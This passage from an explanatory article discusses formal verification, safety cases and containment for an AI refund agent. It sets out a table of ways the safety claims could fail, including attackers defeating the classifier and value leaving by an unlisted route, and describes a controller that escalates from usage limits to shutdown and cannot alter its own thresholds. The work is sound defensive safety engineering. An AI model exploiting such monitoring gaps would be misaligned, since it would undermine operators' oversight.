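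Critics argue that this difficulty undermines the whole approach, because any safety guarantee depends mostly on the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols and not directly to the world, and that nobody can model the physical processes behind the most serious AI risks in enough detail. The model of a shop's returns left out a brick, even though returns are simple compared with the spread of a disease or the reactions of a population.

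Proponents reply that the model needs only enough detail to determine whether the safety specification is met, and that it can represent uncertainty by allowing many possibilities instead of predicting one. In the shop's case, a cautious model would allow a scanned parcel to contain anything. The proof would then fail, and the shop would learn that it has to open the boxes. The operator can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simpler, safer system if they differ.

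This reply works best where precautions are practical. The shop can open every box, although this takes time. If the model also allowed for staff misjudging the contents, the warehouse mixing up parcels and the bank paying the wrong card, it might be impossible to prove any refund safe. A cautious model also helps only if whoever wrote it included the relevant part of the world, in this case the possibility that a parcel's contents could vary. Monitoring can reveal such an omission, but in the brick example the shop would already have refunded some parcels of bricks.

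### Joining proof to other evidence

When a complete proof is out of reach, engineers often write a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Some of that evidence can be a proof, and the rest can come from tests, audits and statistics. The shop's main claim might be that improper refunds will cost less than $20,000 a month:

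| Smaller claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The gate releases only refunds that meet its conditions | Proof about a model, and tests of the code against it | The code differs from the model in an untested case |
| Every refund passes the gate | Audit of credentials, and a nightly comparison with payments | Value leaves by a route that nobody listed |
| The gate releases at most 1% of harmful refunds | Calibration on past cases | Customers adopt a new kind of fraud |
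| Few thieves can defeat the classifier | Tests by hired attackers | Real thieves are more skilled or share methods |
| Staff can stop an attack before losses are large | Alarms and practice drills | Nobody responds in time |

The proof about the gate supports the claim in the first row, but how far it supports the safety of the task and the system depends on the claims in the other rows. If reviewers think each of the last four claims has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20 per cent, the sum of the four chances. This upper limit holds whether or not the claims are independent, and a stronger proof about the gate would not change it.

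The smaller claims must also together imply the main one. Those in the rows above don't yet do so, because they don't limit the number of harmful requests, and losses rise with that number even if the release rate stays at 1 per cent. The shop needs a further limit on how much the agent can pay out.

*Containment*, which limits the damage after something has gone wrong, can provide that limit. Suppose the gate lets the agent pay out at most $30,000 in any 60 minutes. If monitoring detects an attack within an hour and staff turn off the refund tool within another hour, the shop can lose at most $60,000, even if the classifier has failed completely. Engineers can prove that the gate enforces the hourly limit, but they need drills and past incidents to judge whether two hours is realistic. The shop's $20,000 claim is therefore too strong, because one successful attack could cost three times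 as much. The shop would have to lower the hourly limit, respond faster or make a weaker claim.

Eslamimehr's design includes a series of such responses. As monitoring finds more serious problems, the controller can lower usage limits, disable tools, switch to an approved fallback, pause the service or restore an earlier version. It can't change its own thresholds or approve its own return to service. A material change also voids the system's approval, so the developers must evaluate it again and obtain new signatures. The shop should likewise renew its safety case whenever it retrains the classifier.
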